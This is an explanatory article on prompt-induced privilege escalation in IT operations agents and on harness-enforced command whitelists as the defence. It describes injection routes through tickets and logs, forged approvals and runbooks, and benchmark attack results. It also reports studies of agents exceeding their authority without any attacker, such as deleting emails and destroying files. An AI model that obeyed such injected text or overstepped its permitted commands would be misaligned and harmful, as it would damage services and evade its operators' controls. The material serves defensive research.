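# Prompt-induced privilege escalation in operations agents, and command whitelisting as a defence

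## What are operations agents and command whitelists?

An operations agent is a language-model system that diagnoses faults in servers, networks or cloud services and can run commands to fix them. When an alert fires, it does part of an on-call engineer's job by reading logs, metrics and tickets, working out the probable cause, and trying a repair. Because a wrong command can take a service down, the people who deploy the agent can restrict it to a *command whitelist* (many sources say "allowlist"), which lists the only commands it may run.

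But other people wrote much of what the agent reads. A ticket may contain an instruction to disregard the whitelist, or a claim that someone has granted an exception. Such text is an *override instruction*. If the agent obeys and uses its credentials for an operation that its policy forbids, the result is *prompt-induced privilege escalation*. This requires no stolen password or software bug, because the agent's credentials already cover the forbidden operation. When an attacker has planted the instruction in material that the agent reads during its work, security researchers call this *indirect prompt injection*.

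### What happens during an incident

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models in network and IT operations, describes a typical case in which a service becomes too slow shortly after a routine deployment. The agent looks up what changed recently and who owns the service. It then runs a few queries on the telemetry (the logs, metrics and request traces that running systems emit), chosen to distinguish between possible explanations. It uses the results to diagnose the problem and propose a remedy, such as switching off the new feature or moving traffic elsewhere. In the survey's example, any command that changes the system must then pass checks outside the model. The command is applied to a small part of the system first, with conditions set in advance for undoing it.

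These steps repeat, with the output of each command going back into the model's input before the model picks the next step. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) uses the same loop to define agents in general, as models that repeatedly call tools on a user's behalf. In operations, nobody observes the true state of a large network directly, so the agent has to infer it from the incomplete output of its tools, some of which is prose.

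An operations agent consists of a model, tools, a harness and credentials. The *model* receives and produces text, and cannot restart anything on its own. Some of its output consists of *tool calls*, which are structured requests to run a named function or command with given arguments. A *tool* is the function itself, such as a log search or a small program that restarts a service. The *harness* is the ordinary software that builds the model's input, receives its tool calls and executes them. The *credentials* are the keys or account rights under which the commands run. A server accepts or rejects a command based on these credentials, regardless of the conversation that led to it.

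So the power to act comes from the harness and the credentials it uses. The model can only influence what the harness does, but if the harness executes every tool call it receives, that influence amounts to full use of the credentials. *LLM agents security duality*, a 2026 survey of agent security, observes that once a model has tools, manipulating its prompt produces wrong actions instead of wrong text. The defender can block actions in the harness's code, because every action has to pass through it.

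### Which agents can do harm by running commands

Only some operations agents can restart a service. Bilal and colleagues sort tools into those that read evidence, those that propose a change (a report, a plan, a draft configuration) and those that carry out a change. They rank agents on four levels according to the tools each may use. Their evidence base, which closed on 28 August 2026, contains 185 records and includes 13 operational systems that have been built and evaluated.

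| Level | What the agent may do | Systems found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copilot | Search, retrieve, summarise and suggest queries | 1 |
| Analyst | Run diagnostic queries and report a probable cause | 7 |
| Planner-executor | Draft changes and carry out a limited set of approved ones | 5 |
| Closed-loop controller | Detect, repair and verify continuously, within a narrow range of actions | 0 |

An agent can do direct harm by running commands from the moment it gets its first execute tool, which puts the planner-executor and the closed-loop controller on the dangerous side. Copilots and analysts fail in other ways: they waste time, or give advice that the evidence does not support. A false ticket may well lead an analyst to recommend a harmful restart, but a person with separate credentials then has to type the command. (Read access has its own dangers, such as leaking secrets.)

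A general-purpose shell doesn't fit this scheme, because the same tool can print a log file or delete it. For reasons like this, Bilal and colleagues advise against broad shell access as a default and prefer narrow tools with defined arguments.

The counts cover only published systems. Companies also run agents that they describe in product documents or not at all, and according to the survey, its 13 cases should not be used to estimate how common such agents are in general. Still, the agents that can make changes have had little testing. Four of the five planner-executors did execute changes, in an operational case, a testbed, a sandbox or an experiment, but none of the five evaluations covered the whole chain of proposal, independent verification, execution and rollback.

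### Whitelists, denylists and the principles of 1975

For example, a planner-executor might manage two services, a web server called "web" and a database called "db". It is allowed to read the status and logs of both, and to restart "web". It is not allowed to restart "db", because that would interrupt everything that depends on the database, and the team wants a human to make that decision. However, the account the harness uses to run commands can restart either service.

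The team could write this policy as a whitelist with three entries: read status, read logs, and restart "web". Or it could write a *denylist*, which names the forbidden commands and permits all others. Here the denylist would have one entry, restart "db". The two lists have the same effect on these four operations but differ on any operation the team didn't think of. For example, if the account can also stop the database or change its configuration, the denylist permits both operations, while the whitelist already forbids them.

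This choice is an old one in computer security. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of them, *fail-safe defaults*, is to base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion. They argued that a mistake in a list of permissions tends to refuse something legitimate, which somebody soon notices, whereas a mistake in a list of exclusions tends to allow something harmful, which can go unnoticed in normal use. The whitelist's characteristic fault is therefore *overblocking*, the refusal of legitimate operations. This is the safer fault, but during an outage, a refused repair delays recovery by minutes.

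*Least privilege* is the principle that every program and every user should work with only the privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder valued it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. The example agent violates this principle because its job requires it to restart only "web", but its account can also restart "db". Without that extra right, no ticket could lead the agent to restart the database.

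*Complete mediation* means that a system checks every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder extend this beyond normal running to initialisation, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, and an operations agent does most of its work during recovery. They also call for a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and they distrust reusing the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed. An agent does not have complete mediation if its harness checks tool calls but leaves open another path to the same restart command.

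They picture a wall around each protected object, with a door and a guard who compares something he knows with something the visitor holds. In an operations agent, the guard is a *permission check*, code outside the model that decides whether a proposed tool call runs.

Christodorescu and colleagues point out that these principles are harder to apply to agents than to ordinary programs. A developer can list the permissions that a phone app needs because the app does a fixed set of things. An agent receives its task in natural language, and the task can change from one message to the next. For example, an agent that has to comment on an issue in a code repository needs write access to one text box, but if the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, it needs no write access. Christodorescu and colleagues consider predicting the right privileges for each new task an open research problem.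 A command whitelist like the one in the example avoids most of that difficulty, because the team writes it once and it stays the same regardless of what is in the ticket. However, the whitelist is coarse, so it permits restarting "web" even when nothing is wrong with it.

### The confused deputy

An agent with a sensible policy can still restart "db", and the standard account of this kind of failure predates language models by decades. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the administrators gave the compiler the right to write files there. The same directory held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user entered the name of the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's rights,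 found them sufficient and allowed the write, which destroyed the billing records.

The compiler was the deputy. It had authority from two sources, its own licence to write in the directory and the authority of the user who had started it, and it could not specify which one it was using for a given write. Hardy rejected the obvious fixes because a special check for the billing file would miss the other sensitive files in the directory, and a ban on the whole directory would block people entitled to write there. He concluded that the user should pass an unforgeable token (a *capability*) with the request. The token both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it, so the debugging output can only go where that user could already write.

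Recent work carries the idea over to agents. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a definition in terms of R, the set of all pairs of a subject and a resource that the subject may access. A confused deputy attack occurs when an action accesses a target for which

(user, target) ∉ R but (agent, target) ∈ R.

The agent has a permission that the person asking lacks. In the paper's example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The agent has access for administrative purposes, and if it runs the query, it uses its own authority on the employee's behalf.

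The definition assumes that the person asking is an authenticated user who started the task, but a ticket may come from anybody who can file one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three differences from the operating-system case. First, the harmful request arrives as content inside a document, an email or a tool's response, whereas Hardy's user supplied a file name in a slot meant for file names. Second, the decision procedure is probabilistic and depends on the prompt, so the same ticket may succeed on one run and fail on the next. Third, authority is spread over a chain of people, operators, subagents and services, and a restriction can get lost between links. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre goes further in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) and suggests treating language models as an "inherently confusable deputy", on the grounds that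 the technology does not itself distinguish instructions from data.

The terminology is unsettled. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) distinguishes the confused deputy, where the agent is authorised but the use is not intended, from privilege escalation by prompt injection, where the agent acquires or exercises permissions beyond those its task requires. An induced restart of "db" fits both, because the account has permission to restart it but the agent's task does not require that permission.

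### A list in the prompt and a list in code

Now suppose "web" is returning errors. The agent opens the incident ticket, where somebody has written that the whitelist is suspended for this incident and that "db" must be restarted.

The request is plausible, because databases do hang and organisations do record approvals in tickets. Bilal and colleagues say that intent, approval and accountability are often found in tickets and change records. But they class tickets as advisory evidence, below authoritative sources such as policies kept as code, and warn that a ticket's free text can carry injected instructions. The same request could come from an attacker or from a hurried engineer who believes every word of it.

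What happens next depends on where the whitelist is. If the team has written it only into the prompt, the whitelist and the ticket are both text in the model's input. The harness runs whatever tool call the model produces, so whether the database restarts depends on which text the model follows. If the whitelist is in the harness, the harness compares each proposed call with the list before running it. This check doesn't use the ticket's text, so the harness blocks "restart db", which is not on the list, even if the ticket led the model to propose it.

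| | Model keeps to the whitelist | Model follows the ticket |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whitelist only in the prompt | "db" keeps running | "db" restarts |
| Whitelist enforced in code | "db" keeps running | Harness refuses; "db" keeps running |

Anthropic makes the same distinction in its documentation for Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands for software developers. The program, rather than the model, enforces the permission rules, so instructions in the prompt affect what the model attempts but not what the program allows. Including the whitelist in the prompt is still worthwhile because the model will propose fewer calls that the harness has to refuse.

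Training belongs with prompts rather than with code. A developer can train a model never to perform some operation, but Christodorescu and colleagues stress that this guarantee is statistical and holds with a probability that depends on the input. In their example, a guard correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time, and an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. Code can be wrong too. A check may match commands too loosely, or a second path to the database may bypass it. But these errors are the same on every run, and engineers can find them by reading and testing the code.

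The check in the harness also does not depend on whether the ticket is true. Even if "db" has hung and the responsible manager has approved a restart, the harness blocks the restart unless the approval reaches it by some route other than the ticket.

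## How can an instruction make an agent run a forbidden command?

Suppose the team has written the whitelist only into the agent's prompt, and the model follows the ticket that asks for a restart of "db". The restart then takes five steps:

1. The harness begins the model's input with the *system prompt*, the standing text in which the team describes the agent's job, its tools and the three permitted operations. It then adds the task, which is to find out why "web" is failing and fix it.
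2. The model asks to read the ticket. The harness fetches it and appends its text to the input.
3. The harness runs the model on the whole input, and the model produces a tool call to restart a service, with "db" as the argument.
4. The harness executes the call with the agent's credentials.
5. The server checks whether the agent's account may restart "db". It may, so the database restarts.

Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, describe the same path for agents in general. They point out that agents usually have no internal isolation. An operating system restricts an untrusted program's access to sensitive functions, but by default an agent may call any of its tools at any time, even right after reading text from an untrusted source.

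Nothing in the tool call in step 3 records why the model produced it. The harness and the server therefore receive the same request whether the model was following the ticket or had correctly diagnosed a hung database. Afterwards, the server's log shows an authorised account performing an operation that it was entitled to perform. Monitoring software that looks for failed logins or exploited bugs will find neither. (The operating system in Hardy's story had no reason to object either.)

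### Why the ticket can outweigh the whitelist

In step 3, the model assigns probabilities to possible outputs, given everything in its input:

p(next output | system prompt, task, ticket, earlier tool results).

The whitelist makes the agent less likely to run "restart db" and the ticket makes it more likely, but neither can guarantee or prevent the call. Kim and colleagues trace prompt injection to this lack of separation between instructions and data. A processor can mark a region of memory as data so that nothing in it runs as code, but any part of a model's input can affect its next action.

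The NCSC's David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a name, and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the user's input separate, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation, since it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

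Harnesses do label their inputs. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) models an agent's input as a set of messages with different privilege roles, rather than as one flat history. The whitelist would be in a high-ranking system message and the ticket in a low-ranking tool message. Developers train models to give priority to higher-ranking messages. If models reliably followed this ranking, an instruction in the ticket could not override the system message.

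*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tests whether language models use role tags to identify where text comes from. Ye and colleagues wrapped identical passages of web text in the tags for five roles (system, user, the model's own reasoning, its answer, and tool output), then trained simple classifiers to recognise the role from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were the same for every role, the classifiers could only learn the effect of the tags. The researchers then relabelled user messages from 200 real conversations as tool output. Across four models, the classifiers gave these messages a 76% to 88% probability of being user text, and never more than a 20% probability of being tool output. Internally, the models responded more to how the text sounded than to its label.

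Stating that a command came from the user also worked. Ye and colleagues took a fixed command to send away a private file and hid it in web pages that an agent had to summarise, introducing it in 212 different ways. Some introductions declared that the text came from the user. These were 24% of the total but made up all of the top 5% when ranked by a score for how strongly the model registered the command as user text. The score also predicted how often the agent would send the file. Over 1,000 attempts, it did so 2% of the time in the lowest-scoring group and 70% in the highest.

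These experiments used models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may distinguish roles better. None of the attacks involved restarting a service, but the mechanism doesn't seem specific to stealing files. Ye and colleagues also found that text registers less as system text the later it appears in the input, and adding system tags did not change this. If that holds for operations agents, a whitelist near the end of a long system prompt may influence the agent less than the team expects.

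Sometimes the harness gives text the wrong label. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) uses the term "instruction privilege escalation" for cases where the harness moves text from a lower instruction level to a higher one while reassembling the input. Even a model that follows the labels perfectly would then give that text too much authority.

### What is escalated

In classical privilege escalation, someone gains rights they lacked. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the two standard forms on Unix-like systems: vertical escalation, in which an ordinary user exploits a bug to get administrator rights, and horizontal escalation, in which a user gets into another user's files.

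The agent's account has the same rights before and after it restarts "db", but the ticket lets its author make use of those rights. The ticket's author can therefore cause a restart without having an account on the server. If the author is an engineer who could have restarted "db" from her own account, nobody has gained any rights, and the restart only breaches the team's policy on how the agent may use its rights.

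Ji and colleagues define escalation by what the task needs. For a user's request q, let T_q be the minimal set of actions required to fulfil it. An agent escalates its privileges if it takes any action τ for which

τ ∉ T_q.

An action includes its arguments, so restarting "web" and restarting "db" are different actions. Messages to other agents count as well.

A whitelist defines another set, W, which contains the operations the team permits. An action can be outside one set and inside the other:

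| Action | Outside T_q (escalation for Ji and colleagues) | Outside W (breach of the whitelist) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restart "web" to clear its errors | No | No |
| Restart "web" when nothing is wrong with it | Yes | No |
| Restart a healthy "db" because the ticket asks for it | Yes | Yes |
| Restart "db" when it has hung and is causing the errors | No | Yes |

The last row matters most for operations because the agent has the right diagnosis and the restart would solve the problem. The restart is still forbidden because the team reserved that decision for a human.

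T_q is also hard to use as a rule. Ji and colleagues say that it comes from an oracle and is often unknown in advance. When an agent is looking for a fault, the necessary actions depend on what the fault turns out to be. The operations team can write W before any incident, so the definition of prompt-induced privilege escalation refers to the operations a policy forbids. Ji and colleagues' defence, an access control framework, also enforces policies rather than computing T_q.

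Another usage is *semantic privilege escalation*, which *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines as a sequence of individually authorised tool calls whose combined effect exceeds the intended scope. A check that looks at one call at a time cannot detect this. The restart of "db" is simpler because a single call breaks the policy.

### Who supplies the override

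**An authorised user.** The on-call engineer may tell the agent in chat to ignore the whitelist and restart "db". She may be malicious, but more likely she is tired and wants the outage to end. The definition with T_q works poorly here because a restart she asks for becomes part of what her request requires. Under the whitelist, the restart is clearly forbidden, because the whitelist applies to anything done through the agent, whoever asks.

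The definition works better when several people with different rights share an agent. Ji and colleagues demonstrate this with a smart-home agent that serves an owner and a guest. They combined the owner's harmless request to read some messages with a guest's instruction to open the front door, so the agent received both as one request. They report that the attack remained practical even against SecAlign, a method that fine-tunes the model to resist injected instructions.

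A model also can't verify who is typing. According to *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026), language models are optimised to infer roles and authority from language, so someone who describes a system knowledgeably can pass for its owner without a credential. The paper distinguishes this false authentication from an escalation of authority, because a model may accept a claimed identity without letting the person do anything more. The agent would restart "db" only if it accepted the claim and also treated it as a reason to go beyond the list.

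**A third party** who has no access to the agent can write text that it will read later. Bilal and colleagues list the places where such an attacker can put text: tickets, chat and wiki pages, the document stores that agents search, and strings in telemetry. For example, a web server commonly logs parts of each request, so anyone who can send a request can put words into the log. Bilal and colleagues treat such log lines as untrusted, like tickets. They class internal runbooks (written procedures for handling known faults), which are valuable but can be out of date or poisoned, as semi-trusted.

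Ji and colleagues derive five routes from the kinds of message in their formal model of an agent system. Malicious text can arrive in the user's request, in a tool's result, in a retrieved document or in a message from another agent, and a third-party agent can have malicious instructions built into it. Messages between agents matter in operations, where one agent might diagnose faults and another repair them. If an attacker puts "restart db" in a ticket and the diagnostic agent passes it on as its recommendation, the repair agent receives the attacker's request as the diagnostic agent's conclusion.

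An agent could run a forbidden command on its own judgement, even if nobody has written an override. For example, it might read the logs, decide that "db" is causing the trouble and restart it, although the prompt forbids this. Ji and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that agents do not escalate privileges unless "prompted by external adversarial input". They make this assumption to limit the scope of their work and do not claim to have tested it.

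Several benchmarks contradict it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions and built 286 tasks from them. In a typical case, a user asks which emails she could delete, and the agent deletes some. In the sandbox, agents could take unauthorised actions, like the restart of "db" in the example, but could also finish the task without them. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs with four models. They overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious injections (17.6%).

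*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng et al., 2026) tests agents with no attacker present. Each of its 648 test cases offers a permitted but laborious way to do the task and a forbidden shortcut. The models that completed the most tasks took a shortcut in 43% to 61% of runs. Mostly they read more data than the task allowed, which is much milder than restarting a database. The same models used a tool beyond the permitted ones, the closest counterpart to running a forbidden command, in 13% to 19% of the cases.

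Neither set of figures is an estimate of how often agents overstep in ordinary use, since Zhang and colleagues started from known failures and Cao and colleagues describe theirs as a stress test. The permitted way may not always have been open in Cao and colleagues' tests. A human audit of 20 test cases found it feasible in only 70%, although at least one run succeeded without overstepping on 86% of the tasks they analysed. In many of these cases, the agent also had to infer the limits, whereas an operations agent has a written list. But escalation clearly does happen without an adversary, contrary to the assumption. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example closer to operations, in which three of four coding agents destroyed an old environment file after receiving the same harmless request to tidy up.

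The boundary between an override and the agent's own judgement isn't sharp, because the agent has always read something that could influence it. In Cao and colleagues' test cases, the results of permitted tool calls contain assessments of the situation that make the shortcut look like a natural next step, but they contain no orders. A monitoring note that "db" has been slow all morning could have the same effect. It would be an override instruction only if it included an order to disregard the whitelist or a claim that an exception exists.

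A permission check on the proposed call works the same way whatever led the agent to make it, whereas a filter that searches tickets for attacks can't detect an agent overstepping on its own judgement. Anthropic lists four reasons why its coding agent might take a dangerous action, and its answer to all four is to block the action. The reasons are overeagerness, honest mistakes about how far an action reaches, prompt injection, and a model with goals of its own.

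### Open demands and forged authority

An override instruction can openly tell the agent to ignore its rules, or it can falsely claim that the action is authorised, for example by saying that a manager has approved a restart, an emergency procedure is in force, or the runbook prescribes it. Zhang and colleagues test two malicious triggers, one of each kind. One directly commands the unauthorised action, and the other distorts what the agent believes it is authorised to do.

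An open demand to run a forbidden command visibly contradicts the system prompt and resembles the attacks that developers train models to refuse. Ye and colleagues argue that models resist injections mainly by recognising such familiar patterns, which would make open demands easier to catch.

A forged approval doesn't have to contradict the system prompt. Suppose the prompt forbids the agent from restarting "db" without a manager's approval, and a ticket contains a false claim that the manager has approved a restart. The agent can then restart "db" while following its instructions exactly, and it has no way to check the claim from the ticket. A prompt without the exception for approvals is somewhat safer, because the model would first have to decide that an approval can override the prohibition.

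Better recognition of roles would therefore help less against forged authority than against open demands. Ye and colleagues describe tool output as content that the model should incorporate but never obey. A model that did this perfectly would ignore a command in a ticket, but it would still take in a statement that the manager has approved the restart, because learning facts from tickets is part of its job.

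*AGATE* (2026), which presents a defence that tracks where an agent's data comes from, includes tests with forged approvals. In one test, a session file contained a fake record of the user's approval next to an ordinary tool result. Both agent platforms tested copied the fake record into the arguments of a later call, so text from a file became part of what looked like the session's own history. *AGATE* distinguishes between reading a claim of approval, which is all a ticket can contain, and holding the actual authorisation.

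A forged runbook entry doesn't have to claim that anyone approved the command, because agents consult runbooks in order to follow them. Kim and colleagues call this general pattern *data injection*, in which the attacker supplies passive information and the agent acts on it while trying to help. In their example, a user asks an agent to look up how to install a program and then install it, and the agent finds a fake repository whose instructions install something harmful. The attacker never tells the agent to abandon its task. In operations, Bilal and colleagues warn that corrupted "known fix" documents could lead an agent to propose the wrong change. A legitimate runbook written before the whitelist could have the same effect.

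All of this looks like normal operational text. Genuine tickets record approvals, genuine runbooks consist largely of commands, and most incidents are urgent. David C advises against relying on filters for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", since an attacker can reword them endlessly. Filters have a further problem with forged authority, because it uses the same words as genuine text. A filter that removed every mention of an approval would also remove the real approvals.

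A more capable model would not fully solve this. Two tickets can have exactly the same text even though the manager approved the restart in one case and the ticket's author invented the approval in the other. If the rest of the input is also the same, the model is equally likely to restart "db" in both cases. Making it cautious enough to refuse the false request would make it refuse the genuine one too. To tell them apart, the model needs information from a source that the ticket's author could not write to.

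## How often do agents obey, and does a rule in the prompt stop them?

Whether an agent follows an instruction in a ticket to restart "db" depends on the model, the wording of the ticket and the rules in the prompt. Some researchers have planted harmful text in material that agents read and counted how often the agents acted on it. Others have written a rule into the prompt and counted how often agents broke it. The rates range from zero to over 90%, largely because the researchers counted different things.

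### Planted commands in cloud logs

In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) hid commands in cloud logs and had eight models read them as debugging agents. The benchmark has 42 items, such as application logs, error reports and build output, which Shah set up as real resources on Amazon Web Services. Of these, 26 contain a recommended command that would, for example, widen an account's permissions, copy data out or change a configuration, and six contain one that would run an attacker's code. The other ten are harmless controls. An outsider can plant such text without access to the cloud account.

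The agents had three tools for reading data and two for running arbitrary commands. The harness intercepted commands without executing them and ended a run at the first one it classified as dangerous. Each model went through the 32 malicious items five times under each of three prompts, for 160 runs per model per prompt. The *active* prompt allowed the agent to run commands to investigate and fix problems. The *passive* prompt added an instruction to report findings without executing any fixes. The *encouraged* prompt required the agent to execute a fix as soon as it found one.

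| Model | Ran the planted command (active) | Ran any dangerous command (active) | Detected the injection (active) | Ran the planted command (passive) | Ran a dangerous command on harmless logs (active) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 6% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 9% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 9% | 0.6% | 0% |
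| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 10% | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 80% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 72% | 0% | 0% |

An agent that runs a planted fix under the active prompt breaks no rule, because its job includes fixing things. The first column therefore measures how easily a log can deceive an agent. Only the passive prompt contains a rule that running the planted command would break. Under that prompt, four of the eight models never ran the command, three ran it in at most 1.9% of runs, and Llama ran it in 30%. The passive prompt also eliminated dangerous commands on the harmless logs for every model.

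That is good evidence for including a rule in the prompt, but this rule is easy to follow. It forbids every repair, so the agent acts as an analyst rather than a planner-executor and can complete its task by writing a report. Under a whitelist that permits restarting "web" but not "db", the model has to keep making some repairs while holding back from others. Shah also used the same planted text under all three prompts, whereas an attacker who knew about the passive instruction could add a claim that somebody had granted an exception to it.

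Shah gives results for the encouraged prompt only on the controls and the six items that would run an attacker's code. GPT-4o followed those six in 28 of 30 runs, up from 22 under the active prompt, while Llama's count fell from 29 to 19. Neither Claude model followed them under any prompt.

The wording made a large difference. GPT-4o resisted an item marked as a system override in all five runs, but obeyed a command citing an invented operating procedure in all five runs of another item. Devstral attached a powerful access policy to a production account because "the resolution is documented in the logs". Gemini once recognised a planted command as suspicious and removed the web address it would have sent data to, but ran the rest, which changed a production setting.

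Detecting injections also did not stop a model from running dangerous commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 72% of the injections and never ran a planted command, yet it ran some other dangerous command in 19.4% of runs while investigating or attempting a repair of its own. Shah concludes that detection and resistance are separate abilities. Claude Opus 4.6 ran a dangerous command in 25 of its 160 runs, including the planted one in 14. The other 11 runs may have had little to do with the injections, because Opus also ran dangerous commands in 9 of 50 runs on harmless logs. Sonnet ran none on the harmless logs, so the malicious text more probably explains its behaviour.

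Llama ran dangerous commands in 44% of runs on the harmless logs. Some of these logs were reports on resolved incidents and contained the repair commands that somebody had already run. Shah included them to see whether a model would run the commands again. An agent that does this can break a service even when there is no attacker.

Shah also passed everything the agents read through commercial and open-source injection filters. Microsoft's filter and an open-source classifier each caught one of the 32 malicious items, and Google's filter caught none. All three detected the same text when it appeared outside a log. Amazon's filter does not inspect tool results. Shah suggests that timestamps, service names and error codes make a command look like ordinary operational text.

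Both action tools accepted any command, so Shah treats the rates as an upper bound for agents with narrower tools. The harness identified dangerous commands by matching text patterns, which Shah did not validate and calls brittle. The patterns may have matched some reasonable diagnostic commands and missed some harmful ones. These errors would affect the columns on dangerous commands more than those on planted commands. Shah wrote all the items and did not test any production agents.

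### False diagnoses

Shah placed the malicious text directly in the logs. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (USENIX Security 2026), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues worked from outside, with no access to the target and no knowledge of its agent. ("AIOps" is the industry's name for the use of AI in IT operations.) Their tool, AIOpsDoom, sends faulty requests to a public application so that the resulting errors carry the attacker's text into the telemetry. Enough errors also set off the alert that starts the agent.

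The text, a form of the data injection that Kim and colleagues describe, gives a plausible but false cause for the errors and a harmful remedy that fits it. The agent has to find a cause and a remedy, and it can take both from the log with very little effort. Pasquini and colleagues call this *adversarial reward-hacking*, after the tendency of AI systems to satisfy an objective by a shortcut.

The researchers tested three demonstration applications (a social network, a shop and a hotel booking system), two agent designs, two models and three harmful remedies. The remedies were installing software from a malicious source, downgrading a service to a vulnerable version and weakening a security setting. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for 180 runs. The attack succeeded in 90% of runs on average, with 96% for GPT-4o and 84% for GPT-4.1. It still succeeded in 82% of runs against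 the more elaborate agent design using GPT-4.1.

These figures are not directly comparable with Shah's. A run counted as a success if the agent recommended or executed the attacker's remedy, and a language model judged whether the remedies matched. Pasquini and colleagues checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and found no mistakes. When the agent only recommends a remedy, a person can still reject it. But agents often added true details the attacker had not supplied, such as the exact version of the web server. The researchers worry that these details would make the false diagnosis more convincing to a human reviewer.

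Of the 20 failed runs, 13 involved the hotel system, where outsiders could influence only the web addresses recorded in traces. Encoding garbled the text in those addresses. Success was 15 percentage points lower on the hotel system than on the social network, and 12 points lower with GPT-4.1 than with GPT-4o, so an application's logging can matter as much as the choice of model.

For comparison, the researchers kept the same delivery method but replaced the false diagnosis with ten ordinary injection phrases, the kind that tell a model to drop its instructions. They tested these on the combination of application, agent and model that had been easiest to attack. The model was GPT-4o, which had acted on nearly every false diagnosis. None of the injection attempts worked. In 54% of them, the agent identified the text as malicious and proposed countermeasures, and in most of the others it ignored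 the text.

Both models are old. This version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024 and GPT-4.1 from April 2025, and Pasquini and colleagues had already described the attack on them in a 2025 preprint. The experiment clearly shows how false telemetry can steer an agent, but its 90% success rate is a poor guide to how often the attack would work on a current model.

The paper's defence, AIOpsShield, removes outsiders' text before the agent sees it. Before deployment, the team runs the attack tool against its own application with a harmless marker word in place of the malicious text. Any log line, metric or trace that contains the marker has a field that outsiders can fill. A language model then writes a template for each of these records that separates the fixed parts from the fields outsiders control. When the agent requests telemetry, ordinary code matches each record against the templates and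 replaces the untrusted fields with placeholders such as "User#12". The same value always gets the same placeholder, so the agent can still tell when one user caused all the errors.

The three applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates. With the shield in place, none of the earlier attacks succeeded, and Pasquini and colleagues report no practical loss in how well the agents diagnosed faults. But they did not test new attacks designed to get past the templates. Any field that the marker never reached would stay open to attack, and they advise engineers to check the templates by hand.

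This defence suits logs because the application writes most of a log line and the diagnosis rarely needs the attacker's part. It doesn't suit tickets, because the free text contains the report of the fault, and replacing it with a placeholder would remove that report along with any override. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that the shield does not cover attackers who can write to the agent's other sources.

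### Open demands against disguised ones

In both experiments, disguised instructions worked much better than open demands. A far larger data set does not show this difference. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 models. The scenarios involved shopping, email, software development and similar tasks. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates by model ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

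The organisers used language models to sort the attempts into 27 strategies. Several correspond to the kinds of override instruction that could appear in a ticket or a log:

| Strategy | Attempts | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Openly demand that the agent break its rules | 50,086 | 3.4% |
| Pose as an administrator, developer or user | 111,270 | 3.4% |
| Claim an emergency | 64,244 | 3.3% |
| Give a legitimate-sounding reason | 138,511 | 3.5% |
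| Hide the instruction in ordinary content | 103,305 | 3.4% |
| Forge the output of a tool, log or service | 38,100 | 3.7% |
| Invent an error and a recovery procedure | 14,279 | 3.7% |
| Insert fake reasoning for the agent to continue | 13,878 | 4.3% |

The 27 strategies each succeeded between 1.6% and 4.3% of the time, so an open demand worked about as well as a forged authority or an invented emergency.

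The table isn't conclusive, however, because its categories overlap heavily. The average attempt combined four strategies, so many of the open demands also came with a false identity or a forged log. The open-demand category is also loosely defined. The organisers' example is a block of numbered instructions that never mentions any existing rule. Pasquini and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by changing only the text, but they used a single model and stock phrases, whereas competitors could refine an attack after every reply. Most likely, crude demands fail and a skilled attacker can make almost any strategy work occasionally.

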